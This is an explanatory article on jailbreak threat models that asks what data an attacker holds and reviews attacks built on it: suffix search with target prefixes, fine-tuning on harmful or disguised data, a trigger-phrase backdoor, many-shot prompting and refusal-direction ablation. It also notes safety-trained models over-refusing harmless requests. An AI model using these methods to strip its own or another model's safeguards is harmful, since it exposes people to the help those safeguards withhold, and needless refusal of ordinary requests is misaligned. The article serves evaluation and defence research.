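# Threat models for jailbreak attacks: what data the attacker is assumed to hold

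## What does a jailbreak threat model say about the attacker's data?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, for example for help with a weapon or a phishing email. A jailbreak is any technique that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Early jailbreaks were mostly role-play scripts that users shared on forums. Researchers have since automated much of the work, and the survey *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares 34 methods.

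Most of this research tests how well a model's refusals withstand attack. The tester collects harmful queries (requests that the model's developer wants it to refuse) and attacks the model with each one. A judge, which can be a person or a model, then scores whether each reply fulfils the query. The attack success rate is the share of harmful queries that the judge scores as fulfilled. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, slightly simplified, an attack turns a harmful query *h* into a jailbreak prompt *t*(*h*), the model *M* returns a reply *r* = *M*(*t*(*h*)), and the attack succeeds if Judge(*r*, *h*) is true. The judge sees the original query because the jailbreak prompt may look nothing like it.

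An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows what kind of attacker the tester assumed. A threat model specifies that attacker's goal, knowledge, data, access and budget. The goal might be to get an answer to a single query or to find a universal jailbreak, which is one technique that works on most harmful queries in a domain (each tester sets their own threshold for "most"). The budget covers computing time, money and the number of messages the attacker can send.

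The attacker's data is what they bring to the attack. It is separate from their access, which is what they can do to the model. An attacker with black-box access can only send text and read the replies. White-box access also lets them read or change the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or its internal activations (the numbers it computes while it reads and writes). This makes two further attacks possible. Harmful fine-tuning trains the model further to remove its refusals, and contrastive steering changes the activations along a direction found by comparing two sets of queries. Attackers with the same access can hold very different data. For example, two people might use the same chat window, one with a list of questions and the other with the same questions plus an expert's written answers.

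Standard vocabularies tend not to separate the attacker's data from knowledge of the system or access to it. The American standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on predictive machine learning partly by the attacker's knowledge, from white-box (full knowledge of the system, including its training data) through gray-box to black-box (little or none). White-box knowledge includes knowledge of the defence, and some gray-box attackers hold data that resembles the training data. This classification suits an attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel an image, but it has no obvious place for one who wants information from a model and may or may not already hold a sample of it. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) includes the adversary's information in its definition of a threat model, but arranges the attacks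 it surveys by level of access, in five steps from an application's text box up to the training process.

### The items an attacker can hold

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse the request "Write me a sick note from a doctor I have never seen." An attacker who wants the note could hold any of these:

- Harmful queries, *H* = {*h*₁, …, *h*ₙ}. The attacker has the request itself and perhaps a few dozen like it, for a forged payslip or a fake parking permit. Anyone who knows what they want can write these.
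- Benign queries, *B* = {*b*₁, …, *b*ₘ}, which are ordinary requests that the model answers. "Write a thank-you note to my doctor" is one. They matter mainly as a contrast to *H*.
- Target responses, *Y* = {*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ}: written answers to the harmful queries, in the attacker's hands before the attack. Here that means the finished note, with letterhead, diagnosis and dates. An attacker who has it no longer needs the model for this particular note.
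- Target prefixes, *P* = {*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ}, the first few words of a compliant answer, which stand in for a full target response. "Here is your sick note" would do, and the attacker can write that without any idea of what a doctor's note contains.
- A judge, *J*(*h*, *r*), which takes a query and a reply and returns a verdict or a score. The attacker might read the note and decide whether an employer would believe it, or have a second model decide.
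- Known techniques, *K*. The attacker has read, for instance, that role-play gets past some models' refusals.
- Knowledge of the defence, *D*. The attacker knows that a second model reads every reply and blocks anything that resembles a medical certificate.

Some of these items contain or produce others. A target response includes its own prefix, but the prefix reveals nothing about the rest of the answer. An attacker with an uncensored model (a publicly available model whose refusals someone has removed) can use it to write *Y*, though the result will be only as good as that model's knowledge. A helper model that drafts and rewrites prompts is more a resource than a piece of data, but the attacker still has to supply it.

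"Judge" can mean the tester's judge, which scores the finished attack, or the attacker's judge, which picks out the attempts worth keeping during the attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate the two by defining a jailbreak method as a process that takes a system *L*₀, a set of prompts *D*₀ and a judge *J*₀ and returns a set of prompt transformations. The tester then measures those transformations on a target system *L*, with prompts *D* and judge *J*, any of which may differ from its counterpart. Their formal threat model also lists "information" among the conditions that govern an attack, but they leave it to be specified in each study.

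### Four published threat models

Recent papers describe the attacker's access in detail. Xu and colleagues assume that black-box attackers can see the model's replies, adapt their prompts and practise on surrogate models. White-box attackers get parameters, gradients (which show how a small change in the input would shift the output) and architecture. Their survey rules out fine-tuning, access to the training data, and pre-filling, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply and the model continues it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test programme from the consortium MLCommons, assumes an adversary who sends one prompt and sees one reply. That adversary cannot see the weights, the training data, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or the workings of any safety classifier.

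The other two papers each present a new attack. *TASO* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) assumes the attacker has gradients for open models and, for proprietary models, an interface that returns the probabilities of the most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words) along with the text. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker only send and receive text, with a fixed number of queries (ten in the main experiments).

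The four vary much more in how fully they describe the attacker's data. Tan and colleagues come closest to a full list. Their attacker knows the harmful request, has general knowledge of jailbreak techniques, and can use a helper model and an external evaluator. They don't mention target responses, so a reader has to infer from the method that the attacker has none.

TASO is the clearest case of a paper that introduces the attacker's data only after the threat model. Its threat model has a paragraph on the attacker's "background knowledge and capabilities", which covers only access. A few pages later, the algorithm takes a target prefix as an input, calls a judge model and a helper model, and starts from a prompt template that Wang and colleagues adapted from earlier work. While explaining the method, they also say that they have no predefined notion of what a successful reply should look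 like. This amounts to assuming that *Y* is empty, which would have been useful to state in the threat model.

The table records how each paper's threat-model section treats the seven items.

| Item | Xu and colleagues | Maple and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries | implicit | implicit, as "seed prompts" | explicit | explicit, as part of the goal |
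| Benign queries | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Target responses | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Target prefixes | absent, but pre-filling excluded | absent | absent | absent, though the method uses one |
| Attacker's judge | absent | absent | explicit | absent, though the method uses one |
| Known techniques | absent | implicit | explicit | absent, though the method starts from one |
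| Knowledge of the defence | implicit in white-box access | excluded | alignment procedure excluded, filters absent | implicit in white-box access |

A cell can be empty for a good reason. Some methods never use benign queries, and the adversary in Maple and colleagues gets only one prompt, so there is no second attempt for a judge to guide. The pre-filling exclusion in Xu and colleagues is easier to misread. It rules out one way of using a target prefix, but an attacker can still hold the prefix and search for a prompt that makes the model produce it, as several methods in their comparison do. That comparison has columns for access, feedback from the target and whether the attacker needs a helper model, but none for target responses or prefixes.

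One likely reason for the gaps is that public benchmarks give every researcher harmful queries and a judge, so researchers never consider whether an attacker would have them. By contrast, *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2026) includes a paragraph on data, which assumes the attacker has harmful and benign queries but no responses.

### Equal access, unequal data

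If two attacks have the same access and different data, a comparison of their success rates does not isolate the method. TASO's own results show the difficulty. Wang and colleagues split the chance of success by how the reply begins:

Pr(success) = Pr(compliant opening) × Pr(success | compliant opening) + Pr(refusing opening) × Pr(success | refusing opening)

The second product is small, since a reply that opens with a refusal rarely turns helpful. The attacker uses a target prefix to raise the first factor of the first product, by searching for a prompt that makes the compliant opening likely. This does little for the second factor, the probability that a reply with that opening is helpful. Such replies often drift into a refusal or unrelated text, which Wang and colleagues call target string overfitting. To raise the second factor, the attacker needs some way to tell which replies are useful.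 In TASO the judge does this, and the helper model uses the failed replies to revise the prompt.

On Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the TASO paper's table lists a success rate of 88.0% for TASO and 43.9% for GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an older attack that also uses gradients and a target prefix but has no judge. Both attacks have the same access to the model. The extra 44 points could come from the judge, from the borrowed template, or from a longer search, since TASO runs for up to ten rounds. The samples probably differ too, since the GCG figure comes from earlier work and TASO's is based on 50 queries. The table does show TASO beating GCG, but it is much weaker evidence that TASO is the better method for an attacker who has only what GCG needs.

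Chouldechova and colleagues critique a starker example, in which an earlier paper reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, both on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Generation Exploitation was given 392 replies per query, from which a scoring model chose the best, while GCG was given one. If one reply succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 392, that is 98%.

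They object to the counting, but the example also makes an assumption about the attacker's data. An attacker with 392 replies to one query gains little without a way to pick out the good one, and the scorer in that experiment had the same kind of training as the judge that awarded the final marks. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the comparison, selecting replies with the scorer gave a success rate only modestly lower than selecting them with the judge itself, so an imperfect judge was enough there. An attacker with no judge would have to read every reply and know enough to recognise a correct answer.

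A jailbreak can seem unnecessary when the attacker samples many replies and uses a judge to pick out the harmful ones. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 queries from another published evaluation, sent each one unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat, and sampled 50 replies. The judge accepted at least one reply for 83% of the queries. This figure overstates the attacker's success, because many of the queries are barely harmful (one asks for tips on adult dating apps). Still, it is close to the 88% reported in that evaluation for its best jailbreak on the same model, with a somewhat different judge.

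The same problem affects the evaluation of defences. Maple and colleagues found that three of their eight systems gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to the plain queries. They list several possible explanations, including real robustness, evaluator errors, and systems refusing prompts because they look like jailbreaks, whatever they ask for. If the last is right, the good score depends heavily on *K*, because the benchmark uses only techniques already in circulation. A system that has learned to spot those may do no better than any other against a new one.

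Results on hardened models, which have had extra training meant to resist jailbreaks, show how much a score can change with the threat model. Without any target responses, Chen and colleagues raised the average harmfulness score of such models from 6% to at least 50%, and mostly above 70%. Their attacker can also alter the model's activations, so the increase is evidence about access at least as much as about data. To measure the effect of data, a test would have to hold access and budget fixed and add one item of data at a time.

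## What can an attacker do with target responses?

Target responses are useful mainly for getting answers the attacker does not yet have. A model trained on or prompted with some harmful answers will often answer other harmful queries.

### Training on harmful pairs

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a given response to each query in a set. If the attacker holds harmful queries *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ and a response *y*ᵢ to each, training changes the model's weights θ to reduce the loss

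L(θ) = −Σᵢ log Pr(*y*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ; θ) = −Σᵢ Σₜ log Pr(*y*ᵢ,ₜ | *h*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ,<ₜ; θ)

where *y*ᵢ,ₜ is the *t*-th token of the *i*-th response and *y*ᵢ,<ₜ is everything before it. Training goes through each response token by token and makes the next token more likely, given the query and the response so far. Every term in the sum contains a piece of some response. A query without one adds nothing, so an attacker who holds only queries cannot compute this loss, even with full access to the weights.

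Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that the attack needs few responses. Their attacker either has an open model's weights or pays a developer to fine-tune a model on uploaded data without releasing the weights. They fine-tuned models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful queries with responses from Anthropic's red-team dataset, a collection of attempts to get harmful replies from a model. They then tested the models on 330 other harmful queries, with GPT-4 as the judge, and counted only the replies that got the highest harmfulness score.

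Fine-tuning on ten pairs raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of less than $0.20 through OpenAI, and 100 pairs raised it to 91.8%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, ten pairs raised the rate from 0.3% to 50.0%, and either 50 or 100 pairs raised it to about 80%. The training and test queries did not overlap, so the attacker's answers need not concern the request they want the model to fulfil. In principle, an attacker could fine-tune a model on ten abusive letters and then get it to write a fake sick note.

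In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) suggest why ten examples could undo so much safety training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 of these pairs and measured the loss at each token position. The loss started out much higher on the first few tokens of each response than on the rest, and six training steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

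Their explanation is that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful queries. When they forced the version without safety training to start with a similar refusal, its share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. If they are right, target responses remove refusals mainly through their first few words, and the attacker could do without much of the rest.

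For part of this analysis, Qi, Panda and colleagues needed harmful answers to all 330 test queries, so they generated them with a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo that the 2023 attack had already jailbroken. An attacker with a small set of harmful responses can therefore use it to jailbreak a model and generate many more.

The attack also works on open models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) fine-tuned five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples. Attack success rates rose from between 0.3% and 8.7% to about 97% for all five. The average harmfulness score was 0.83 on the main benchmark and about the same on one other, but only 0.31 on the lowest.

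Defences have changed more. Goel and colleagues estimate how risky each batch of training data is, and hold the model closer to its original behaviour when the risk is high. With this defence, training on the same 300 examples produced attack success rates of 2% to 9%. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could use the defence, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has downloaded the weights and can train without it.

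A company can also screen what customers upload, but this screening was weak in 2023. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17% of the queries and 21% of the responses in the set of 100, and the fine-tuning service flagged none. A stricter filter was possible, since the GPT-4 judge gave all 100 the highest harmfulness score. Testing the model after training can also miss harmful behavior. Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained a model on examples of refusals mixed with harmful pairs that contained a trigger phrase. It gave harmful replies to 4.2% of queries without the trigger and 63.3% of queries with it.

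Some later attackers disguise their responses. In 2024 work on covert malicious fine-tuning, Halawi and colleagues encoded harmful queries and responses so that each training example looked innocuous. Such an attacker can get past a filter but still needs just as many harmful answers.

### Training without harmful answers

Attackers can also use training data that contains no harmful content. Qi, Zeng and colleagues wrote ten short conversations in which the model takes on a new, completely obedient identity and begins its answers to ordinary requests with a fixed promise to comply. This identity-shifting attack requires benign queries, benign responses and a target prefix, all of which anyone can write. Training on the conversations raised the share of harmful replies from zero to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4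 judge flagged any of the ten conversations.

Fine-tuning on ordinary data also made the models less safe. After one pass through Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. A customer could cause this by accident. An attacker would want to know which benign examples do the most harm.

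He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for them by resemblance to harmful data. One of their methods compares the model's internal state at the end of each example. The other compares gradients, meaning the direction in which each example would push the weights during training, and gives a benign example *z* the score

score(*z*) = ⟨*g*(*z*), *g*_harm⟩ − ⟨*g*(*z*), *g*_safe⟩

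*g*(*z*) is the gradient for that example, *g*_harm is the average gradient over ten harmful queries paired with harmful responses, and *g*_safe is the average over the same queries paired with safe responses. The angle brackets denote how closely the directions of two gradients match. A high-scoring example pushes the model towards harmful answers and away from refusals.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and tested it on 520 harmful queries. Random examples from Alpaca gave an attack success rate of 13.0%, compared with 66.5% for examples selected by the gradient method and 71.0% for those selected by the internal-state method. Training on 100 explicitly harmful pairs gave 65.8%. The gradient method needed the safe responses to work. Without them, the examples it ranked as least harmful did at least as much damage as those it ranked as most harmful.

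This attacker still needs target responses, but only ten, and never trains on them. The selected examples were mostly lists and maths problems, and He and colleagues found that random maths data did more damage than random general instructions. An attacker who knew this might be able to pick such data by eye, without any target responses, though presumably with weaker results.

In October 2026, *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for the ten harmful answers too. The method starts from benign queries and their ordinary answers. It keeps the answers unchanged and rewords the queries so that the model is more likely to refuse them, though the requests are still harmless. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer where it would have refused, and some of that change carries over to harmful queries.

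They also compared this with the older approaches on three more recent models. The table gives the average harmfulness of replies to one set of harmful queries, from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

| Training data | Harmful responses needed | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit harmful pairs | one per example | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |
| Benign answers, reworded queries | none | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
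| Benign examples chosen by resemblance | ten, for the selection | 1.20 | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| Identity-shifting conversations | none | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Ordinary benign data | none | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

The two older benign methods barely work here. The models, training set-up and scoring all differ from those behind the earlier results, and Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested their identity-shifted models with the same obedient persona in the prompt, so this is not a clean replication. Still, it would be a mistake to quote 87% or 71% as if they applied to current models.

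Wang, Hu and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to how often the model refused the queries before training. Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of the queries in the harmful pairs and 34% of the reworded ones, but only 8% of the identity-shifting queries and 2% of those chosen by resemblance, so in the last two cases training had little refusal to overwrite.

They tested this by rewording the same 100 benign queries at four strengths while keeping the answers unchanged. As the share of queries that the model initially refused rose from 6% to 88%, harmfulness after training rose from 1.07 to 2.03. Each level had only one training run, but the design isolates the effect of the data unusually well because nothing else varies.

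However, training on benign queries that the model initially refuses does not always make it comply with harmful ones. In another experiment, they added alarming keywords to benign queries. When the keywords sat together at the end, the model refused 94% of the queries before training, but the attack success rate on harmful queries after training was only 5%. When the same keywords were scattered through the text, the model refused 91% before training, and the attack success rate afterwards was 69%. They interpret this to mean that a model can learn to ignore words in a predictable place without becoming less likely to refuse elsewhere.

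In one run with 1,000 reworded examples, 94% of replies to harmful queries contained no refusal phrase, but the average harmfulness score was only 2.47. The model had mostly stopped refusing without becoming very helpful. Training on pairs of harmful queries and responses may work better because it also shows the model what a harmful answer looks like, but only a matched comparison of training with and without responses could establish that.

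Benign-looking data is most useful against a company that screens uploads. But the rewording relies on the probability that the target model gives to a refusal, and Wang, Hu and colleagues produced a separate dataset for each open model they attacked. An attacker with the weights has no filter to get past and could use harmful pairs instead. Against a closed model, an attacker would need either those probabilities or a dataset made for one model that also works on another. NOICE, an attack by Kazdan and colleagues (2026), may suit closed models better. It trains on harmless requests with responses that first refuse and then comply.

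### A target prefix as a partial response

If refusals depend mostly on the first few words of a reply, an attacker can try to control those words and leave the rest to the model. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, the best-known attack of this kind, along with a two-part benchmark. In the "harmful strings" part, the attacker has a specific output in mind and succeeds only if the model produces it word for word. In the "harmful behaviours" part, the attacker has an instruction and succeeds if the model makes any reasonable attempt to carry it out.

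The two parts describe attackers with different data and aims. In the first, the attacker already holds the string and might want to embarrass the developer or measure how far an outsider can control the model's output. In the second, the attacker wants information and has a query but no answer.

Zou and colleagues considered using a full target response for harmful behaviours as well and decided against it. A query usually has many acceptable answers, and the model may find others more natural than the one the attacker wrote. A full answer also fits only one query, while they wanted a single suffix (text added to the end of the prompt) that would work for many. Their attacker therefore writes a short affirmative opening *p*ᵢ for each query and searches for the suffix *s* that makes those openings most likely:

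minimise over *s*: −Σᵢ log Pr(*p*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ + *s*)

This is the fine-tuning loss with the prefix *p*ᵢ in place of the response *y*ᵢ, except that the search changes the prompt instead of the weights. The prefix normally restates the request, as in "Here is your sick note", because a bare "Sure" is too easy to get. For example, a suffix that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also produce "Sure".

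On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG extracted 57% of the exact strings and succeeded on 56% of the behaviours when it attacked each one separately. The similar figures don't mean the tasks are equally hard, since the scoring differs and the strings average only 16 tokens. The universal suffix matters more to an attacker without answers. Zou and colleagues used 25 queries and their prefixes to find one suffix that worked on 84% of 100 new queries.

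An attacker who can pre-fill the model's reply does not need a search. Qi, Panda and colleagues pre-filled replies with increasingly long pieces of harmful answers, and attack success rates rose from near zero to over 50%. They took the pieces from answers they had generated with the jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. An attacker without any answers could not write the longer pieces, so the results for those pieces assume the attacker has some target responses.

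The main objection to the prefix, which also came up with TASO, is that it reveals very little about the rest of the reply. *AdvPrefix* (2024) describes two faults in the standard "Sure, here is" opening. It is misspecified, because a reply can match it and still be incomplete or off topic. It is also overconstrained, because the search may fail to make that exact wording likely and end in a refusal, even though another opening would have worked.

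Sometimes the prefix doesn't match the query. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) lists prompts from a standard benchmark next to the prefixes supplied with them. In one pair, the prompt is a request for a romance-scam script, but the prefix introduces a technical-support scam. A search that succeeded in making the model produce this prefix would steer it towards the wrong answer.

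One remedy is a better prefix, which *AdvPrefix* tailors to both the query and the target model. In one comparison, this raised attack success from 39% to 73% on Llama-2 and from 70% to 80% on Llama-3. The attacker still holds no full response but, as in TASO, needs a judge, in this case to identify which prefixes lead to useful answers.

Other attacks do not use the prefix. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks* tests an objective based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible outputs. This objective requires no target text, and the search still found some highly harmful replies. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) runs the GCG search on the model's internal activations and does not use the dataset's target strings. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, its best version got a reply without refusal phrases for 91% of queries, compared with 76% for standard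 GCG after the same number of steps.

Those percentages count any reply that lacks certain phrases as a success. Two other scoring methods in the same study gave standard GCG a success rate of zero. The 76% therefore shows that GCG suppressed the usual refusals, which is what it optimizes for, but is not evidence that it obtained anything harmful.

### Example answers in the prompt

Many-shot jailbreaking uses target responses without any training. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which a user asks harmful questions and the assistant answers them, then adds their own query. The model tends to continue the pattern. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues found that on several tasks, the attack failed completely against Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256.

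Each example in a many-shot jailbreak pairs a harmful request with an answer, the same data that supervised fine-tuning needs. Anthropic's research summary, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, notes that the answers run from a sentence to a few paragraphs. An attacker might have to write hundreds of them. Anil and colleagues say that people could do this by hand, but they generated theirs with a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions and has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They add that an open model of this kind would also work. Anyone with access to such a model can produce the responses easily, but an attacker doesn't need the jailbreak if the model can already answer the final query.

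The amount of data needed depends on the task. Some of their tests used yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, where a target response is a single word. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models tested on these questions adopt the harmful behaviour. This is little evidence of how hard it would be to assemble 128 written answers about weapons.

More examples help in a predictable way. If *n* is the number of examples, then on average

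−log Pr(harmful response | *n* examples) = *C* · *n*^(−α) + *K*

where *C*, α and *K* are constants that depend on the model and the task. When *K* is zero, each doubling of *n* shrinks the left-hand side by the same proportion. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated this power law on Llama 3.1 8B. Anil and colleagues also found that further safety training made a harmful reply less likely at the start but did not reduce α, the rate at which extra examples help. The attacker then needs more responses, which is a cost but not a barrier.

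Knowledge of other techniques can make up for some of the missing data. Combining the examples with an existing black-box jailbreak reduced the number of examples the attack needed. Later work has improved how the examples are chosen and presented, but the attacker still needs to have them. *PANDAS*, from 2025, improves on an attack that draws its examples from a pool of unsafe question-answer pairs.

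An attacker who wants help with a biological weapon but has no example answers on that topic cannot build the standard prompt, so Anil and colleagues tested examples from other topics. When the target query was about deception, examples about discrimination alone failed, but a mix of examples from all the other categories worked about as well as examples about deception. Most of the other target categories they tried showed the same pattern. The attacker still needs a large and varied set of harmful answers, which uncensored models can supply for many topics, but does not need an answer to their own question.

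## What can an attacker do with harmful queries alone?

An attacker with white-box access can remove a model's refusals without having any harmful answers. The usual method is contrastive steering, which changes the model's activations and requires only harmful and benign queries. Anyone can collect benign queries, so the harmful ones are the only data that could be hard to get.

The main evidence on how much an attacker can do this way comes from Chen and colleagues, whose attacker holds both sets of queries but no responses. They consider this realistic because such an attacker wants to learn from the model, not teach it. Their attacker can read and change activations while the model runs but cannot compute gradients. Anyone who can edit an open model's activations can normally compute its gradients too, so this restriction makes more sense as a limit on memory, because computing gradients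 takes much more memory than running the model.

### Why two sets of queries are enough

Steering needs no target responses because a safety-trained model's activations already differ between harmful and harmless queries before it generates any output.

Suppose the attacker gives the model two queries, "Write me a sick note from a doctor I have never seen" and "Write a thank-you note to my doctor". Once the model has read a query, its activations at any one layer are a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The two lists differ for many reasons, including the wording, but if the model is about to refuse one request and answer the other, part of the difference must reflect that. If the attacker averages the lists over a hundred queries of each kind and compares the two averages, differences in the wording of individual queries largely cancel out, leaving whatever separates one set from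 the other.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, turned this into a jailbreak. If *x*(*q*) is the model's activation after it has read query *q*, their direction is the difference between two averages:

*r* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *x*(*h*ᵢ) − (1/*m*) Σⱼ *x*(*b*ⱼ)

The formula contains harmful queries *h* and benign queries *b*, but no response *y*. The attacker gets the rest of the information from how the model reacts to these queries.

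They tested 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless queries to compute candidate directions and another 32 of each to choose among them. When they removed the part of the activations that lies along *r*, the models answered harmful queries they had previously refused. When they added *r*, the models refused harmless queries. One declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The second result matters because damage to a model might also stop it refusing, but would be unlikely to produce a coherent refusal to discuss yoga.

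Arditi and colleagues then made the change permanent by editing the weights. They tested it on HarmBench, a public set of harmful queries with its own judge. The attack succeeded on 78% to 84% of queries for the edited Qwen models, from Alibaba. On the two smaller Qwen models, this matched the success rate of GCG run on each query separately. The edit did little other damage, and in the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5.

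Attack success rates on Llama 2 were 4% to 23% with the default system prompt, which contains safety instructions, and 61% to 80% without it. An attacker who runs the model on their own computer can leave the prompt out, so the higher figures apply to this threat model.

Even this attack needs some feedback, because the attacker has to check which candidate direction stops the refusals. But detecting a refusal is much easier than judging an answer, since models tend to refuse in a few stock phrases.

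Defenders can push activations along the same direction to make refusals more likely, but *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) points out that this happens for any input, harmful or not.

### What the direction picks up

Arditi and colleagues call *r* the "refusal direction" because of what it does, and acknowledge that they don't know what it represents. It could represent something like "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name.

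This is difficult to settle because the model refuses the harmful queries and answers the benign ones, so harmfulness and refusal coincide in the data. The two sets also differ in topic, moral tone and often phrasing, and the average difference between them includes all of these. Chen and colleagues point out that the same sets could train a classifier to distinguish ethical requests from unethical ones, or requests about cakes from requests about bombs.

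A cleaner comparison would be between harmful queries that the model answers and harmful queries that it refuses. But an attacker who had harmful queries that the model answers could already get some of the answers they want.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, show that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. They examined harmful queries that three open models accepted and harmless ones that the models refused. At the end of the user's request, the models' activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the formatting that follows the request, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse.

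They also took harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and asked the model whether each request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, while steering along the refusal direction left it at no. An attacker can therefore get either direction from the same two query sets, depending on where they measure the activations.

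The answer may also vary by model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares four models and finds that refusals track harm in two and broader moral content in a third. The result for the fourth is unclear.

A more mundane problem is that a classifier can learn how harmful queries are phrased instead of what makes them harmful. Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) trained classifiers to separate harmful from benign queries using the model's activations. Accuracy was above 98% on new queries from the same datasets, but a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each query with something innocuous but keep the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The activation classifiers labelled most of these queries as harmful,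 and accuracy fell to 8–37%. When GPT-4o rephrased the same innocuous queries, accuracy rose to 83–100%.

These classifiers were meant to detect harmful queries, not to steer a model, and a direction that separates two sets may not affect behaviour. The direction that Arditi and colleagues found clearly does affect it. The confound is better understood as noise, in that some of the steering changes topic or tone instead of refusal.

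Research on steering in general supports this. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven types of prompt for finding a direction. None was clearly best, but the resulting directions often differed. Steering worked better when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. For refusal, a noisy direction may be good enough, at least on ordinary models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for 11 sets of refusals, but steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much.

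### Steering hardened models

Chen and colleagues tested whether this works on 12 hardened models, which between them use eight defences. Some disrupt the model's activations on harmful queries, some are meant to make the model unlearn harmful knowledge, and one, TAR, trains the model to withstand tampering with its weights.

The attacker had 100 pairs of harmful and benign queries from the data of Arditi and colleagues. The attacker used 50 pairs to find the direction, then used the harmful queries from the other 50 to choose the best version. The attacker did not use the remaining 50 benign queries.

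Chen and colleagues ran the test on 200 other harmful queries. Three judges scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. Two of the judges, a model fine-tuned for the task and a rubric applied by a larger general model, come from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). The third is the HarmBench classifier. Averaged over models and judges, the new attack scored 0.70. The best of five earlier variants, the direction-removal method of Arditi and colleagues, scored 0.24.

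The older method's average of 0.24 includes zeros for the three of 12 models where it found no usable direction. On the other nine, the averages recalculated from the published scores are 0.32 for the older method and 0.68 for the new one, so a large gap remains.

The missing results matter far more in a second comparison, on seven general-purpose models without special defences. There the older method produced a direction for only two models, and its reported average is 0.22. On those two, it scored 0.77 and the new method 0.80. It failed on the other five because its filter discarded every candidate direction. The filter rejects any direction that does not induce refusals or that disturbs the model's answers to benign queries. Arditi and colleagues had found working directions for two of the five failed models using 160 pairs, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the filter may be too strict.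 A missing result here is therefore weak evidence that the model resists steering.

The paper's claim that scores reached at least 50% on every hardened model holds only for the rubric, the most generous of the three judges. Averaged over all three, the scores were 0.35 on TAR and 0.45 on another model, R2D2.

R2D2 scores low partly because it is a poor model that often refuses ordinary requests too. These refusals also make the attacker's data less useful, because a benign query only works as a contrast if the model answers it. When Chen and colleagues removed the benign queries that R2D2 would not answer and made some other adjustments, its score rose to 0.81. TAR's resistance looks more genuine. Chen and colleagues attribute it to training against changes to all of the weights, which is a broader kind of tampering than steering.

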